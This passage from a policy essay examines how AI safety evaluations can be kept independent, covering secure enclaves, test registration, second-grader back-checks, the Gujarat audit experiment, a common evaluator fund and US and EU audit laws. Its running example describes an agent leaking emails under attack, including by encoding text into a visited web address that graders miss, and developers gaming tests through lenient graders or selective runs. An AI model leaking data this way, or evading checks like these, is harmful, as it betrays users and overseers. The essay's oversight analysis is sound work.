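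Enclaves can have security flaws too. Meta uses them so that its AI can summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed that system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). If the developer owns the building, it may also have physical access to the machine, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves are not designed to withstand someone with that access.

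Promptfoo could use the same technology. If OpenAI ran the hosted attacks and graders in enclaves, a company testing a Claude agent would no longer have to reveal the agent's weaknesses to OpenAI. Such uses are still rare, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

Even a flawless enclave proves only that a particular test ran on a particular model. If someone forgot to give the hotel agent an email tool, its pass would be worthless, but the signature in the log would still be valid. The developer could also test ten variants on its own machines and send only the best one to the enclave. Even a sound result can stay secret. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini, and nobody published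 a safety score.

### Registering tests and listing every run

Registration makes it harder to withhold a result. Before running a test, the developer would file a public entry naming the model version, the test, the grader, the number of runs, the pass mark and a publication date. If the date passed without a result, customers would know one was missing. The developer could not hide a bad result by pretending it had never run the test, as the sellers in Dye's model can.

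A register can help even if it misses the developer's private runs. Suppose the developer with ten equally leaky variants tries them all in private and registers only the winner. If the registered test uses new pages, the chance of a published pass falls from 98 per cent to roughly one in three. Private runs can still help the developer find a variant that really is safer, which is what customers would want.

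A developer can also use its own tools to decide not to register at all. Customers could learn something from a missing entry only if every new model had to take the same set of tests, and someone would need the authority to require that.

Registering every engineering test would be impractical for a developer that runs the hotel test each night, and the entries would reveal its plans to competitors. It would make more sense to require registration only for results that the developer shows to customers or regulators. For other runs, the testing software could automatically send a hash of each one to a log kept by an outside body. The log would show the number of runs without revealing their contents. If the tool is open source, however, a developer could remove the logging code before running the test.

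Reporting standards apply after the tests are over. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published guidance on automated evaluations, which Australia's Department of Industry summarises in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, track versions of their code, and check detailed results for errors. Following this advice would fill many of the gaps in the published results for GPT-5. However, the guidance excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, so it would not cover the hotel test.

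Recording the settings also doesn't show how many variants a developer tried. A useful report on the ten variants might read, "ten variants, 200 pages each, leak rates from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent, median 6". A customer who read this would not mistake 3.5 per cent for the agent's usual leak rate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. They want audit reports to follow a standard structure that states the scope, reasoning and level of confidence. They also want auditors to choose the measures themselves instead of confirming ones the company picked. The second proposal addresses a problem that reporting rules don't, since a developer can fully report every run of a test that is too easy.

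### Back-checks with a second grader

In a back-check, a second party repeats part of an evaluation to see whether the first report was true. Grading often takes the fewest resources to repeat, because the second party can use the existing responses instead of running the agent again.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 responses from its agent. The default grader marks 42 of them as failures, or 4.2 per cent, so the agent passes under a 5 per cent limit. The bank then gives the same responses to a grader from another company, which marks 54 as failures, or 5.4 per cent. The totals differ by only 12, but the graders disagree on 40 individual responses:

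| | Second grader: fail | Second grader: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Default grader: fail | 28 | 14 |
| Default grader: pass | 26 | 932 |

If the graders are right whenever they agree, there are between 28 and 68 real failures, a rate of 2.8 to 6.8 per cent. To narrow this down, someone at the bank reads the 40 disputed responses. Suppose 17 are real failures, 5 flagged only by the default grader and 12 only by the second. The total is then 45, or 4.5 per cent, and the agent passes.

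The review also shows how many errors each grader made on the disputed responses. Exactly one grader was wrong on each of the 40. The default grader made 21 errors, missing 12 failures and raising 9 false alarms, and the second grader made the other 19. The default grader's figure of 4.2 per cent was close to the truth mainly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, which might not happen with another agent.

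This works only if the graders don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent sometimes leaks an email by putting its text into a web address and visiting that address, and both graders look only for sent messages. Both would pass these responses, so none would be among the 40. Six such leaks would raise the true total to 51 and make the agent fail, but the bank wouldn't find them however carefully it read the disputed cases.

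To look for shared mistakes, the bank has to read responses on which the graders agreed. It can easily read all 28 that both marked as failures, but the 932 that both passed are harder to check. If the bank reads 100 of them at random and finds no failures, it can't rule out about 26 hidden failures with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out six, it would need to read about 370, more than nine times the number of disputed responses. The bank could read far fewer for an agent with a leak rate of about 2 per cent, because even 26 hidden failures would leave that agent under the limit.

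Choosing graders from different model families should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same ones. MLCommons grades AILuminate with a group of safety models. Combining verdicts can improve accuracy, but it also hides disagreements, so an evaluator that combines them should publish how often its graders differed. The people who settle those disagreements also need a written definition of failure, or they may disagree about whether, for example, drafting a stolen email counts.

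A back-check of the grading can't show that the attacks were too weak or that the developer left out other runs. Its reliability also depends on who does it. The bank's own staff may want the agent to go live, and a reviewer whom OpenAI pays may be reluctant to criticize OpenAI's grader. In Gujarat, the pollution experiment had other auditors repeat randomly chosen readings, so the first auditors could not know which of their results would be checked.

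## Ways to separate ownership, payment and choice of evaluator

The back-checks in Gujarat were part of a larger reform that also changed who chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the whole reform on hundreds of factories. The experiment is the best evidence so far that auditors report differently when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them.

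### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the air and wastewater. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

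These safeguards didn't work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them.

The researchers and the state regulator chose 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a new system. It made four changes:

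- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

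Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some factories that were still under the old system. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new system reduced this to about 5 per cent.

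Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They too reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the new system did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

The factories also cut their pollution by 28 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely punished small violations severely, but it usually threatened to close factories or cut off their power when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where a bad report put them at risk of severe penalties.

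The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because factories in the new system got all the changes at once. It had too few factories to test the changes separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work.

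There is weak evidence that two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks, had effects of their own. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Audit firms whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so a government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same fall in false reports.

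Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state. According to 3ie, which supported the research, the regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and cited the study in a revised version in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a factory. Factories pay a fixed price.

The experiment suggests that banning ownership would not be enough, because outside auditors filed false reports when factories hired them. It provides no direct evidence about ownership, though, because it changed how factories hired auditors and not who owned the auditors.

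The auditors and engineers also measured pollution in the same standard way, but sharing a method could be a weakness in AI testing. Suppose an assigned evaluator uses a lenient grader and reports that the hotel agent fails 4.2 per cent of attacks, when the true rate is 6 per cent. A back-checker using the same grader would also get 4.2 per cent, and the evaluator would earn the top bonus for accuracy. Back-checkers would therefore need to use a different grader or have people mark a sample by hand.

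### Rules about ownership

The most direct rule would bar developers from owning companies that evaluate AI models for others. AEF-1 allows an OpenAI subsidiary to present itself as an independent evaluator of Anthropic's models, and this rule would prevent that. Regulators would have to decide how large a stake counts as ownership and whether to include stakes held by a developer's major shareholders.

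But this ban would not affect Promptfoo's main use. When a bank tests its agent with Promptfoo, the bank is the evaluator and OpenAI only supplies the software. A ban on owning the tools would cover this case but do a lot of damage. Developers need tools to test their models during training, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish these from the tools developers share with others. A strict ban could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Petri, which the UK's AI Security Institute found useful. Founders might also start fewer testing companies if some of the most likely buyers were not allowed to acquire them.

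A narrower rule could leave ownership alone and restrict how evaluators use the tools. In legally required tests, an evaluator could use attacks or a grader from the company under test or its competitor only after checking them against examples marked by hand. This would be much less burdensome than a ban and would deal directly with the lenient default grader.

Regulators could also require OpenAI to put Promptfoo behind a firewall, as US law requires toymakers to do with laboratories they own. A separate team would set the public defaults and report any pressure from OpenAI's managers. But OpenAI bought Promptfoo to build its technology into Frontier, so engineers on both sides of the firewall would need to work together. OpenAI would also still pay the team, so its managers might be able to use pay to retaliate, as Boeing's managers could against employees who acted for the aviation regulator.

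### A common fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay for evaluations without choosing who carries them out. Under their plan, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need a licence or similar approval to assess AI systems against stated criteria. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which IVOs qualify. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies and would assign and pay the evaluators.

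Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The fund would first reject bids with inadequate methods, expertise or security, and compare costs only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to a chosen evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

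The fund would pay the evaluator after each agreed stage of the work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Suppose six evaluators qualify and one is lenient. If the developer chooses its evaluator, it can hire the lenient one every year, and the other five may soften their reports to compete. With random assignment, the developer gets the lenient evaluator one time in six, and leniency brings that evaluator no extra work.

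Kalkar and colleagues borrow from financial auditing and drug review, but neither works quite as they propose. American public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the US government's review of their trials, but they still run many of those trials. Oostrom found that drugs looked better in trials sponsored by their makers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Gujarat's current scheme is closer still because it separates the choice of auditor from payment in every audit.

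The fees would have to be compulsory. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust employs the board's members, so Meta cannot simply dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. But the board depends on Meta to add money to the trust, and developers could put similar pressure on a voluntary fund by withholding contributions.

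The proposal also deals indirectly with evaluation tools. Companies that supply infrastructure could give the fund technical advice but could not vote on awards or judge their own work. If this rule covered testing software, OpenAI could not help select a bid that relied on Promptfoo. Evaluators would also need evidence beyond a tool's popularity that their methods work, so Promptfoo's 350,000 users would not count as proof that its default grader is accurate.

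Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in this proposal, since several of them work for organisations in the evaluation field that might receive money from the fund. The Gujarat results are better evidence for the proposal than their own argument, which does not include a trial of the fund.

### Advice, rotation and government testing

Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Since 2002, US law has restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. One drawback of the proposed ban is that whoever found the hotel agent's leaks may know best how to fix them. The evaluator could still describe the problem and explain what evidence would show that the company had solved it.

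This ban might not cover Accenture's main conflict of interest, because Accenture sells its help with Claude to its own clients rather than to Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition against other significant business with developers is broader and would cover Accenture and Anthropic's joint business group.

Rotation would limit how long an evaluator and a developer can work together. Gujarat's old three-year limit did not prevent false reports, probably because an auditor that had to leave one factory still needed others to hire it. Rotation also means losing what each evaluator has learned about a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where understanding a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. This probably also applies to frontier developers, whose internal systems are complicated. Rotation would not necessarily change the tools either,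 since successive evaluators could all use Promptfoo with its default grader.

If a government did the testing itself, the developer would neither choose nor pay the evaluator, and the testers would not depend on the developer for repeat business. But an agency may struggle to hire specialists if the law caps its salaries, and a new government could cut its budget or change its priorities. Public officials can also defer too much to a company, as some FAA managers did with Boeing. Government testers do not always make their own tools either; the UK institute, for example, has used Petri.

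### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main legal measures in the EU and the United States take different approaches:

| Measure | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer, within the Code's conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer, within the law's conditions |
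| California SB 813 | No | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | A state agency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Yes, twice a year | The US Department of Commerce |
| White House accord | No | The developer |

The measures in force or enacted either require outside evaluation or have a government approve the evaluators. Only the two federal proposals do both, and neither had become law by October.

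Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The developer has to arrange this testing and will normally pay for it. The Code allows exceptions, so signing it does not guarantee an outside evaluation of every model. The requirement concerns who conducts the evaluation, so an independent evaluator could presumably satisfy it with a tool that the developer owns.

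Illinois has the strictest law, which the governor signed in July (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the audit fee is the only financial tie allowed.

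This rule would bar OpenAI from hiring an auditor it owned. It might also bar Anthropic from hiring Accenture, depending on how broadly officials interpret "financial interest". But it applies to ties between an auditor and the developer it audits, so an evaluator partly owned by Anthropic could apparently still audit OpenAI.

The Illinois audit also has a limited purpose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. The act requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had run every test it promised without judging whether the tests were good. The rule on financial interests would not stop the auditor from using Promptfoo to check those tests.

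The developer needs to publish only a high-level summary of the audit, within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Customers may therefore learn that a developer passed without learning which tools were used.

Under California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, an organisation can gain official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that want an evaluation can presumably choose and pay their own evaluator. The requirement for documented methods might reveal which tools an evaluator uses, but it doesn't bar evaluators from using tools that developers own. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

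Connecticut's pilot lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit. If companies can choose and pay their evaluator, this benefit gives them a reason to look for the most lenient one. The state's control over the standards limits this problem, though an evaluator could still use a weak tool to judge whether a system meets them.

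The two federal proposals would license evaluators of frontier models. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct and override some state AI laws. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, neither proposal creates a common fund, and both let developers choose among licensed evaluators. Licensing could exclude evaluators that developers own, but only if the government made this a condition of the licence. The government would have to decide separately what to require of evaluators' tools.

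Leading developers continue to choose and pay their own evaluators under their voluntary accord with the White House. No law would force them to stop using their own tools or to change an arrangement that outsiders considered too close.

### Objections to compulsory outside evaluation

There may be too few evaluators to assign. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the state, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and many of their staff have professional or social ties to developers. If eight organisations qualify but five have recently worked for a developer or taken its money, only three can evaluate its models, and the developer will soon learn how each of them works.

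The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to phase in the rules. Illinois' delay until 2028 gives evaluators about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators qualify for particular kinds of work and form teams, with one organisation accountable for the result. Better pay might help too. Gujarat's new fee, for example, was almost twice the average under the old system.

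Security is a harder problem if developers have to admit evaluators they did not choose. A developer might fear that an evaluator would leak a trade secret or take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they can take off the premises, and requiring cooling-off periods before they join a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body or its contractor do the vetting, so that a developer could not use security as an excuse to exclude a critic.

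A developer could still withhold evidence on security grounds. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an arbitrator would settle disputes over withheld evidence, and the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer would then gain less from secrecy, because hiding the results of the hotel test would not earn it a passing result.

Compulsory evaluation would also be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that Gujarat's reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. No comparable estimate exists for AI, where a serious evaluation may need many specialists and a lot of computing. Kalkar and colleagues would limit compulsory evaluation to riskier uses. For example, a company might need an evaluation to screen job applicants with a model, but not to draft emails with the same model.

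The fee is also hard to set. If it is too low, evaluators will cut corners, as Gujarat's auditors did, and if it is too high, companies will pay for work they don't need. The Gujarat researchers could estimate the cost from the regulator's standard charges for taking samples, but there are no similar standard prices for evaluating an AI agent.

Companies and politicians could capture the system too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois', but that the state dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Developers can also try to influence what counts as a serious result. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that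 could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

A central fund would let an administration steer work to evaluators that share its views, or assign the harshest evaluators to a developer it disliked. Evaluators might also share assumptions about which dangers matter, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that current proposals focus too much on catastrophic risks. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would leave less room for favouritism than their committee would, but it would not help if the licensing body had already excluded everyone with a different view.

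Methods for assessing AI risks may not be ready for legal requirements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what the term means. Gujarat's regulator could require standard measurements because engineers already knew how to measure pollution. AI evaluators still disagree about basic questions, such as whether an agent has failed if it drafts a stolen email but doesn't send it.

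A law could make this worse by naming an approved tool. If regulators approved Promptfoo, evaluators would have a reason to use it even when another tool was better, and OpenAI could change the official test by updating the defaults. Regulators could instead approve a way of checking tools. For example, they could keep a secret set of hand-marked responses, replace it regularly, and require every grader to reach a minimum accuracy on it. Evaluators could then keep using Promptfoo, but OpenAI would have to fix a lenient grader before anyone could rely on it for a required test.
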